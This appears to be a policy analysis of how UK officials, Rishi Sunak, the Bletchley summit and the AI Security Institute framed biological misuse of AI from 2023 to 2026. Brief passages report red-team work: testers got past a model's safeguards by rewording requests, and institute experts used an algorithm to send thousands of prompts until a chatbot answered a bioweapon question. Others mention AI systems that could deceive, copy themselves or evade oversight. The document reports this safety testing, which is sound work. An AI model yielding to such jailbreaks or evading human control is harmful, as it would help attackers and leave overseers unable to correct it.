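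The table gives the risks in the order in which each text presents them. The order for the foresight paper comes from its summary.

| Order | Security assessment (to 2025) | Foresight paper (future frontier AI) | Sunak's speech (no date given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber-attacks | Disinformation and misinformation | **Chemical or biological weapons** |
| 2 | Weaknesses in digital systems | Cyber-attacks or fraud | Terrorists spreading fear and destruction |
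| 3 | Loss of trust in information | Easier access to harmful information | Crime, including cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse |
| 4 | Political and social influence | Harmful or biased decisions | Loss of control |
| 5 | Insecure use and misuse | | |
| 6 | **Weapon instruction, including for biological weapons** | | |

Cyber-attacks come first or second in both annexes. Sunak placed them third, in a sentence about criminals, and did not mention that officials considered digital risks the most likely and most damaging in the near future.

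Sunak also described the danger from weapons in stronger terms than officials had used in the security assessment. They had written that AI could help someone "assemble knowledge" for an attack, whereas he talked about making weapons easier to "build". His statement could still be true, since building a weapon takes knowledge, but it also takes materials and equipment, which officials expected to remain obstacles. In its press release about the three papers, the UK government used a third verb, saying that the summit would cover the use of AI "to design bioweapons", which it mentioned after cyber-attacks.

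Sunak was more careful about loss of control. He said it would happen only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over it yet. He added, "I don't want to be alarmist." He then called "these risks" uncertain and unlikely. The phrase might have included biological weapons, but he had just been talking about human extinction, so a listener could easily have concluded that the reassurance applied to superintelligence and not to his warning about weapons.

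### How the press reported the papers and the speech

Before Sunak spoke, the BBC had published a story based on the security assessment, *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*, which largely followed the assessment's order. It began with cyber-attacks and loss of trust in online content, then said in the next sentence that the technology "could even" help terrorists plan biological and chemical attacks. The story mentioned the obstacles to such attacks and the officials' view that these were falling, but omitted that the officials were almost certain supply chains would remain an obstacle.

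After the speech, several news organisations put weapons first in their reports. Reuters' *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023) did so in its opening sentence. *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers* (Stickings, 2023), in the Emirati newspaper The National, began with the spread of chemical and biological weapons, followed by terrorism, child abuse and "out-of-control machines". The BBC's *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* appeared in different versions. The one carried by FBC News in Fiji (2023) opened with the weapons, while the BBC's own opened with Sunak's plan for an AI safety institute.

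Some headlines left biological weapons out of Sunak's warning. The Daily Express used *'Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons'* (Spyro, 2023), and the Indian broadcaster NDTV used *Rishi Sunak Says AI "Could Make It Easier To Build Chemical Weapons"*. Both articles quoted his full phrase lower down.

Other outlets focused more on extinction. Sunak had quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and LBC based its headline, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), on this comparison. For GB News, Cooke (2023), in *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, started with extinction and then quoted the line about weapons. In the Spectator, Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" for the Prime Minister because of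 his remarks about superintelligence. City A.M.'s *No10* drew on the foresight paper's statement that nobody could rule out an existential threat, but also reported that the government's experts thought one "highly unlikely".

At least two reports mixed up the annexes. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) credited the Government Office for Science with the findings about terrorists, which came from the security assessment. It also changed "weapons development" to "bioweapons" in its summary. Manila Bulletin's *New dangers and fears Sunak outlines AI risks ahead of summit* (2023) attributed the same findings to a study written with the support of 50 experts. It put weapons first among the ways that AI might help terrorists, although officials had listed them fifth of six. The foresight paper had one sentence on terrorist weapons, in an imagined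 scenario, but readers of either story could have thought that the scientists and company researchers who contributed to it had jointly warned about such weapons.

Specialists who commented on the reports found them less alarming than they had expected. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said he was "relieved" that officials had concentrated more on known, near-term risks. His colleague Lionel Tarassenko, who had contributed to the foresight paper, doubted that anyone could learn much about long-term risks without data. Rachel Coldicutt, who studies the social effects of technology, told the BBC that the reports revealed a gap between "the political position and the actual technical one". She was talking about futuristic threats in general, but the speech and the annexes show the same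 gap in their treatment of biological weapons.

### Whether the speech distorted the assessments

Sunak's defenders could point out that his sentence about weapons matched the documents. He said only that AI "could" make weapons easier to build if people got things wrong. Officials had written that the barriers to such weapons were falling and that generative AI could speed this up. His phrase "these reports" also covered the discussion paper, which had a passage on biological and chemical risks. He published all three documents, so anyone could check his summary.

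They could also argue that likelihood is a poor guide to what a prime minister should mention first. Suppose AI-assisted fraud is certain to do 100 units of harm each year, while an AI-assisted biological attack would do a million units but has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The attack's average yearly harm is then 1,000 units, ten times that of fraud, so it would be reasonable to mention the attack first. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average falls to 10 units and fraud is the bigger problem. The right order depends on a probability that officials did not estimate in any of the papers.

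Another difficulty with this argument is that officials had ranked the risks by impact as well as likelihood, and judged that digital risks would have the highest impact up to 2025. They were probably thinking of the harm they expected within 18 months, since they can hardly have meant that the worst possible cyber-attack or fraud would be deadlier than the worst possible epidemic. Over a longer period, or in the worst case, biological weapons could well come first. Sunak could have been ranking the risks in one of those ways, but he did not say so.

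Sunak put loss of control last in the speech, although he linked it to human extinction, so the order does not fit a ranking by severity. It does not fit a ranking by likelihood either, since crime would then have come before biological weapons. He may have chosen an order that worked well in a speech, moving from weapons to terrorists to criminals and ending with the strangest danger. He was also introducing a summit whose organisers had already made biological attack a leading example of misuse.

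The case against the Prime Minister rests mainly on his presenting the list as what the reports had found. He put the weapons warning first, although officials had placed that danger last in one annex and barely mentioned it in the other. He would have been entitled to choose the order if he had given the warning as his own view. He also left out the physical obstacles, the one point about sophisticated attacks on which officials had been almost certain. Officials had also cautioned in the security assessment that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people from adopting useful technology.

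On balance, Sunak described the danger accurately but misrepresented how prominent it was in the annexes. He could have avoided this by saying that biological weapons were among the gravest risks but that cyber-attacks and fraud were much more likely in the next two years. This would have fit in the speech, since he made the same kind of distinction about loss of control a few sentences later.

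## What delegates agreed about biological risk, and how the emphasis was received

Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Six days later, delegates at Bletchley Park discussed the danger in more modest terms, and the declaration their governments agreed that day does not mention weapons.

### The roundtable on misuse

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired the first roundtable on 1 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), the participants thought that GPT-4 and similar models "make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks", such as cyber-attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. They expected these risks to grow, because future models would very likely be more capable, more accurate and easier for bad actors to obtain. They wanted governments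 to add to the safeguards that companies had begun to build, and to work with industry and experts on testing.

A week earlier, the UK government had written in its discussion paper that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to what web search already provided. The roundtable summary does not specify what delegates were comparing GPT-4 with or give any evidence for their claim, so it is unclear whether they contradicted the government. The more natural reading is that they thought GPT-4 made attacks slightly easier than web search did, since there is little reason to single out the latest models unless they change something. If so, they were claiming a small uplift that no published study had shown.

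The reference to designing weapons is also hard to support. Sandbrink had linked that danger mainly to biological design tools, and nobody had shown that a beginner could design a biological weapon with a language model.

Participants at the roundtable nevertheless called the risks to the public "significant" and wanted "decisive action now". This is compatible with "slightly easier", because even a small rise in the chance of an epidemic could matter a great deal, and much of their case was about future models. But Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI company Inflection, told reporters at the summit that he saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size presented "any significant catastrophic harms", according to TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). He did think the industry might have to consider a pause within about five years, as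 models became 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger.

The summaries are not transcripts but points that British officials discussed with each chair and published the same day, as hosts of the summit and not as a statement of British policy. The officials also seem to have reused their own earlier work. The summary on loss of control includes a warning that AI could pose an existential threat if "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", a phrase the Government Office for Science had used in its foresight paper the week before. "Slightly easier" may therefore be an official's paraphrase of a conversation in which some people were more worried and others less.

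### The roundtable on loss of control

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Participants found current systems "relatively easily controlled" because these systems needed human prompts, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. They concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that could substantially escape human control. But they thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems.

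Delegates believed that AI had already made misuse a little easier, but saw loss of control as a future problem, if it was one at all. Even so, only the summary on loss of control mentions a possible pause in AI development. For misuse, delegates asked for research, safeguards and testing. One explanation is that they thought safeguards could work against a person who asks a chatbot for help, but were less sure that anything would work against a system people could not control.

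Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a third roundtable, on unpredictable advances. Participants noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous, which makes it harder to guard against misuse. They were talking about AI in general, but the point applies especially to biological design tools, since scientists had released most of them openly.

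### What the Taskforce showed delegates

The Frontier AI Taskforce had promised 10-minute demonstrations on the first day, including one about misuse. In February 2024, its successor, the UK AI Safety Institute, described demonstrations on societal harm and on AI systems that act by themselves, but not the one on misuse. It is therefore not publicly known what delegates saw about biology, if anything.

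It did publish the main findings of its pre-summit research on misuse, two of which directly concern biological risk.

The first came from a comparison of language models with web search. In many cases the two gave users about the same level of information, although the models were sometimes faster. For some uses, the models could also coach people and help them solve problems, which might give the models an advantage over web search. But the models were often wrong, and the institute warned that they might make a novice less capable. It did not say how many people took part or how it measured their performance. It also did not name the fields it tested, so it is unclear whether the finding covered biology.

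If officials had this result in time for the roundtable, it would explain the phrase "slightly easier" well. It would also mean they left out an important qualification, because the roundtable summary does not mention that a chatbot's mistakes might hold an attacker back.

The second finding was explicitly about biology. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Guessing on a test with four options would score about 25%, so the questions were probably open-ended, unless the early models failed to answer in the required form. Either way, progress was rapid, but the test did not measure uplift, and the institute gave no scores for human experts or people with a search engine.

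The institute also tested companies' safeguards, with help from its contractor Faculty. Users got round one model's safeguards immediately by making simple changes to their wording, and obtained help with an unspecified "dual-use task". More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and people with fairly little skill could use them. This finding made the roundtable's concern more credible, because a refusal offers little protection if users can easily get round it, but it does not show that the answers they obtained were useful.

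Ministers gave the demonstrations more weight than the institute did. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) told Parliament that the demonstrations and the discussion paper had informed delegates of the "impact and urgency of the key risks". The institute later wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience what current systems could do and what might come next, and that the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research".

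### The Bletchley Declaration

The declaration, as published by the UK government, mentions biotechnology once. After describing the risks of intentional misuse and of "unintended issues of control", the 28 countries and the European Union wrote that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The same sentence also expresses concern about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation.

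The biological danger became less specific as the summit went on:

| Document | Date | Wording most relevant to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Summit introduction | 25 September | A bad actor using new AI capabilities "in biological or cyber-attacks" |
| Summary of the misuse roundtable | 1 November | Attacks "slightly easier", including the design of biological or chemical weapons |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | Especially concerned about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" |
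| Chair's summary | End of the summit | Misuse "particularly pressing", with no mention of biology |

The UK government's September paper, *AI Safety Summit introduction*, referred to attacks and to combating misuse "by non-state actors". The declaration contains neither idea. Its sentence on the subject refers to "biotechnology", which is an industry and a field of science, so it covers accidents as well as attacks. It also applies to both of the summit's main risks. The September paper treated biological attack as an example of misuse, whereas the signatories were also concerned about AI systems that behave in unintended ways in biotechnology. The declaration would therefore cover a system that helped a well-meaning laboratory make something harmful by mistake, which falls outside the September description of misuse.

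The omission of non-state actors is surprising because in September British officials had reportedly sought a joint statement about "rogue actors". Perhaps some governments objected to the emphasis on attacks, or the drafters wanted a short phrase that matched "cybersecurity". It is impossible to tell without the earlier drafts. After the summit, CSIS still predicted that consensus on preventing the development of dangerous biological agents should be fairly easy to reach.

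The UK government's November press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together as causes of "particular concern". In early September, biology had been the leading public example of the danger. The addition of disinformation was a larger change of scope, since officials had said in September that other forums were dealing with it.

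#### What the signatories promised

The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, mostly through existing international bodies. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. They also agreed to support a network of research on AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They imposed no requirements on developers but encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

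None of these promises is specific to biology. A government could keep all of them without screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing a model's knowledge of pathogens or restricting biological design tools. President Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, was more concrete. As CSIS noted, it required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a lower threshold of computing power than other models.

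The declaration still had some value. China, the United States and the European Union had all endorsed a statement that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and had named biotechnology as a field of special concern. Other governments and researchers could cite it later. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group made a more practical agreement. According to the UK government's statement (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies would work together to test the next generation of models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Biological misuse fits easily under national security. China was not in this group. TIME pointed out that the companies' commitment was partly not new, because three of them had promised Britain early access to their models in June. Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed.

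### The Chair's summary

In its closing summary as chair, the UK government reported that participants saw misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". The summary did not mention biology, biotechnology or weapons of mass destruction. It described election interference, which several attendees expected in the near future, more specifically than any other form of misuse.

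The summary also lists ideas that participants wanted to discuss again. Some suggested that in certain circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and others wanted governments to test models while companies were still training them. Either measure could help prevent biological misuse, but someone concerned only about cyber-attacks or loss of control could have proposed the same measures.

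Officials may have left biology out of the summary because the roundtable papers had covered it and the summary had to cover two days of discussion in ten pages. Even so, it is hard to argue from these documents that biological weapons dominated the meeting, since the subject shared one of the eight roundtables, and possibly one 10-minute demonstration, with cyber-attacks.

### The objection about present harms

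On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

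They complained that the companies building frontier AI would attend while most of the workers and communities affected by it would not. They also thought the government was speculating about remote "existential risks" when algorithms were already getting people fired, computer profiles were affecting who could borrow money, and the police were using discredited methods to predict crime.

At a Royal Society event on 25 October, Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that the emphasis on frontier risks reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks", according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. His company released models for anyone to download, so it had a commercial reason to dislike talk of dangerous capabilities. At the same event, Gina Neff of Cambridge University warned that a few companies might come to control the technology on which the rest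 of the economy depended, a problem she said the summit would not address.

The signatories did not mention biological weapons in the passages Cantwell-Corn quoted, and their argument fits biology only in part. No known biological attack had involved a chatbot, so the danger was speculative, unlike unfair dismissal by algorithm. But the danger did not depend on a superintelligent machine or human extinction. Terrorists had already tried to make biological weapons without AI, and the open question was how much a chatbot would help them. A person could reasonably reject the summit's interest in existential risk and still want the government to answer that question.

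#### Kamala Harris's speech

On the summit's first day, the US vice-president spoke at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) warned of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions" and said that such threats demanded global action. She then asked whether other harms were not also existential, such as when an older man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, or when an abusive partner threatens a woman with faked explicit photographs. She wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

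CSIS described Harris's speech as a more diplomatic version of what the summit's critics were saying. That is a fair account of her views on scope, but she described the biological danger in stronger terms than the misuse roundtable did and counted it among threats to the existence of humanity, which the British foresight paper had not done. She wanted to add present harms to the agenda without removing anything.

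#### The roundtable on societal risks

The official programme also covered the critics' concerns. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford researcher and former member of the European Parliament, chaired a roundtable on what frontier AI might do to society. Participants concluded that known frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They recommended making better use of existing law, measuring the effects of AI on society and giving citizens a say in how governments used it.

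This is much stronger language than "slightly easier". If the four summaries on risk are a fair guide, delegates' most alarming judgement about existing systems concerned democracy and rights, not biological weapons. The participants gave no evidence for it, just as the misuse roundtable gave none for its own judgement, and they used "existential" in Harris's broader sense, so the two judgements are hard to compare. But the roundtable on democracy and rights is evidence against the claim that the summit ignored such harms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that the scope seemed to have widened late in the preparations, and welcomed the change. She still thought there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

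### The organisers' replies

Officials had tried to anticipate the objection in September, when they wrote that the summit's focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" and that other international bodies were working on them. After the summit, the UK government reported that dealing with frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with dealing with existing ones. Matt Clifford said the small venue limited attendance to 100, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, but about 150 people came. The venue's size does not explain how the organisers divided the places between companies and campaigners.

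The reply about exclusivity is right that a government can, in principle, test chatbots for biological knowledge and also regulate unfair dismissal. But ministers have limited time and money, so their actual choices matter. According to the House of Lords report published three months later, the new AI Safety Institute would have about £400 million until the end of the decade, while a government competition for ideas on reducing bias in AI had £400,000. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the institute also studied bias and other effects on society, and the government paid for other research on trustworthy AI. It still suggests that safety testing had become the larger priority.

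Biology alone can explain very little of this imbalance. The institute would also test for cyber-attacks, loss of control and societal harm, and would have needed much of the same staff and computing power even if officials had never mentioned biological weapons.

### The House of Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, gave the critics some support from Parliament. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and concluded that the government was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

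To show the change, it set out a timeline of 2023. In April, ministers asked the Taskforce to build up British capabilities in AI and encourage people to adopt safe models. In September, they renamed it and stressed its role in evaluating risk. That summer they also closed the AI Council, which had advised on the growth of AI in Britain, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

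The government's witnesses disagreed. Angela McLean, its chief scientific adviser, said the work remained balanced though the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth argued that national security was urgent and had to come before opportunities. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, accepted that the tone had shifted between innovation and risk, and said the government had closed the two advisory bodies to become more agile.

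Unlike the unions, the committee worried mainly that Britain would miss the commercial benefits of AI and come to depend on foreign companies, though it also wanted more attention to bias, disinformation and other near-term harms. The TUC and a technology investor could each have cited its conclusion to support quite different policies.

On biology, the committee was closer to the government than its general criticism suggests. It called existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, "exaggerated" and said it should not distract policymakers. It considered catastrophic risk, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in Britain or tens of billions of pounds in damage, unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. Its first example of a catastrophic risk was a biological or chemical release, followed by destructive cyber tools and the failure of critical infrastructure. It expected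 near-term dangers such as fraud and terrorist propaganda each to do much less damage.

The parliamentary committee thought the government had become too preoccupied with safety, but it still wanted more work on catastrophic risks, including biological ones. It called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot" and recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. The UK Parliament's guide to the report, *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), lists biological attacks first among the catastrophic risks and describes the lack of warning signs as a priority to address.

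But the committee's evidence on biology was no better than the government's. It wrote that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. Its source was the MIT classroom exercise, whose limitations it did not mention. It added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. It also thought hostile states might be interested, a possibility the summit papers had mostly left aside.

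### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union returned to a more specific description of the biological risk. They agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk. Their examples included a model that could give non-state actors meaningful help in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, and a system able to evade human oversight. The Seoul statement thus restored the September pairing of misuse and loss of control, which the Bletchley Declaration had blurred. It also included a version of the uplift test, since help had to be "meaningful" to count.

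Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was more demanding than anything companies had agreed to at Bletchley Park, but the commitments were voluntary and each company set its own thresholds. How much they protected against biological misuse depended on those thresholds and on how well each company could measure the extra help a model gave to someone attempting such misuse.

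Governments at Seoul also promised to keep supporting the scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio had agreed to lead at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This support gave biological risk a regular place in the summits' scientific work, even when political leaders preferred to discuss other topics.

France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the main declaration was about access to AI, sustainability and the future of work. Britain and the United States did not sign. The British government's reasons included the lack of attention to national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, noted that Bletchley had recognised the risk of AI making bioweapons easier to create. It suggested that a narrower approach to governance, focused on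 security risks, might now be more practical than the broad international agreement Britain had once hoped for.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on development, economic growth and wider access to AI. Safety was one of seven themes, and none was specifically about biological risk.

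## How biological risk became a standing task of the AI Security Institute

The international summits moved on to economic growth and wider access to AI, but biological misuse remained a permanent area of work for the British government. The AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has studied it under three prime ministers and both main parties, though biology was at first a fairly small part of its broad remit.

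### The founding paper

Sunak announced the institute in his speech of 26 October 2023. A week later, on the summit's second day, Donelan (2023) told the chair of a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the government would publish the institute's functions and scope that day. The institute inherited the Frontier AI Taskforce's chair, researchers and safety tests. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the Taskforce's other work, looking for uses of AI in public services and building up British capabilities, would stay in the science department.

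In the founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials gave the new body a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They expected its early tests to cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning what a model could do for someone with bad intentions
- societal impacts, such as bias, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy
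- the strength of safeguards and security
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself

Biology appeared only within the first area. Officials gave five examples of dual-use capabilities, listing "biological or chemical science" second, after cyber-crime and before persuasion, disinformation and acquiring weapons. In the introduction, they illustrated misuse with disinformation, cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, but not biological weapons, although Sunak had put chemical and biological weapons ahead of every other danger a week earlier.

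Officials included bias and discrimination in one of the institute's four areas, though they had kept both off the summit's agenda. They kept the summit's exception for narrow AI with a high potential for harm, which allowed the institute to test biological design tools.

Officials argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". The argument applies especially well to biology, because a university can study chatbot bias but could not check a model's answers about weapons against classified information. The institute therefore had a reason to specialise in weapons long before ministers added "security" to its name.

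### A shorter list in 2024

Hogarth reported that by February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before their release. He had also recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts. The institute published its approach to testing in February as well.

A summary on the institute's website, apparently from later that year, lists fewer risks. AISI wrote that it tested models for "cyber, chemical, biological misuse" and autonomous capabilities, and tested how well their safeguards worked. Persuasion and disinformation were no longer among the examples of misuse, and societal questions came under separate research on "societal resilience". If the summary does date from 2024, the institute had named biology as one of three forms of misuse before any minister announced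 a new direction.

### The change of name in February 2025

Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, seven months after the party took office. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said that Britain could not get the benefits of AI without reducing its risks.

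The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks that the institute's new name was meant to reflect, followed by cyber-attacks and then crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Bias had been part of the institute's 2023 remit, but its founding paper included no proposal to study freedom of speech. Ministers did not explain the phrase, but they may have wanted to reassure critics who feared that research on disinformation would turn into policing opinion.

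The government also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, including on how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which societal impacts had the same standing as dual-use capabilities, but they fit the shorter list on the website better. The new name probably confirmed a narrowing already under way and ruled out a return to the original breadth.

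Ministers informed Parliament ten days after the announcement, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), sent the same day, gave the chair of the Commons science committee a fuller explanation. Kyle wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He had also told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

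In the letter, Kyle addressed loss of control, which the press release had not mentioned. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

#### Supporters and critics

Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised in the press release that his company would keep working closely with the institute, whose job included testing Anthropic's Claude models. He also had another reason to be friendly, because the government used the same release to announce an agreement with Anthropic that included exploring the use of those models in public services.

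Critics objected to both the narrower scope and the new partners. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quoted the technology site The Register, which summed up the policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI" as long as nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page made the milder point that safety covers more than security.

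The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on Dstl and interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' own vulnerabilities could threaten national security. In his letter, Kyle described a narrower aim of assessing what advanced AI could do in dual-use science. The Taskforce had hired contractors to do similar work in 2023. This does not rule out AI Now's concern, because a defence laboratory that learns what a model can do may also find uses for it.

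### The remit since the change of name

Loss of control soon returned to the government's standard list of risks. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding powers. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that the institute studied "cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems". UK AISI uses nearly the same words in its research agenda and adds that it cannot publish all of its methods and aims because the work is too sensitive.

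| Document | Chemical and biological misuse | Loss of control | Societal harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, November 2023 | One of five examples of dual-use capabilities | One of four areas for tests | One of four areas for tests |
| Website summary, apparently 2024 | Two of three forms of misuse | Tests of "autonomous capabilities" | Separate research on "societal resilience" |
| Press release, 14 February 2025 | First example of a security risk | Absent | Bias and freedom of speech excluded |
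| Kyle's letter, 24 February 2025 | First example of a security risk | Risks "from the models themselves" | Bias handled elsewhere in the department |
| Lloyd's answer, October 2025 | Listed with cyber risks | "Risks from autonomous systems" | Absent from the list |

Less of the societal research ended than the table suggests. In 2025 the institute published a study of how chatbots can change people's political opinions, and manipulation of human behaviour was still one of its main subjects in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Bias and discrimination were the subjects that ministers clearly removed.

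### The chemical and biological team

The AI Security Institute's Chem-Bio team works full time on the risks from chemical and biological weapons. Its job advertisements are the best public account of its work. In one from summer 2026, the institute said the team's purpose was to evaluate frontier and narrow models in chemistry and biology and give the government and its partners an accurate view of the risks. The institute called the team one of its "most consequential paths to impact" and expected it to work more closely with AI companies and the security services over the following year.

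The Taskforce had named no biosecurity specialist on its staff in 2023. By August 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting a virologist, advertised as *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, and a specialist in AI models trained for biology, advertised as *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The second post partly answers the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's complaint after the summit that specialised biological tools needed separate attention.

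The team also studies people. Before it was renamed, the AI Safety Institute advertised for a scientist to measure how AI helps experts and non-experts with scientific tasks. The methods were online studies, randomised laboratory trials and projects inside organisations. Such studies can measure uplift.

Another post, which requires security clearance, combines inspection with advice. AISI wanted someone to review AI developers' own assessments of their models and safeguards, help define which levels of capability should cause concern, and "serve as a biosecurity resource for developers". Combining these roles makes practical sense because a company that learns of a weakness will want help fixing it, but the same person may end up judging a safeguard they helped to design.

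None of these advertisements gives the team's size or budget. The New York Times reported that the institute as a whole had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. Staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down far more from AI companies. Ministers had promised in the founding paper to keep annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

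### How a finding reaches a company or a minister

Reporters from The New York Times watched part of the process in May 2026. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name. Xander Davies, who leads this work, said his team shares such results with the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

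Whether a novice could do anything with the answer is for the Chem-Bio team to find out.

The process does not oblige companies to act. Officials said in the founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its influence depends on companies wanting to fix the problems it finds, or fearing what the government might do if they don't.

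The institute advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, which Downing Street published the next day. The institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

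Much of the research never becomes public, and the institute shares some of it only with certain companies and government agencies. This secrecy is understandable for work on biological weapons, but it makes the research difficult for outsiders to judge. Parliament has had trouble with the institute too. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. His inquiry was about AI and jobs, not weapons, but his objection was to how the institute treated Parliament in general.

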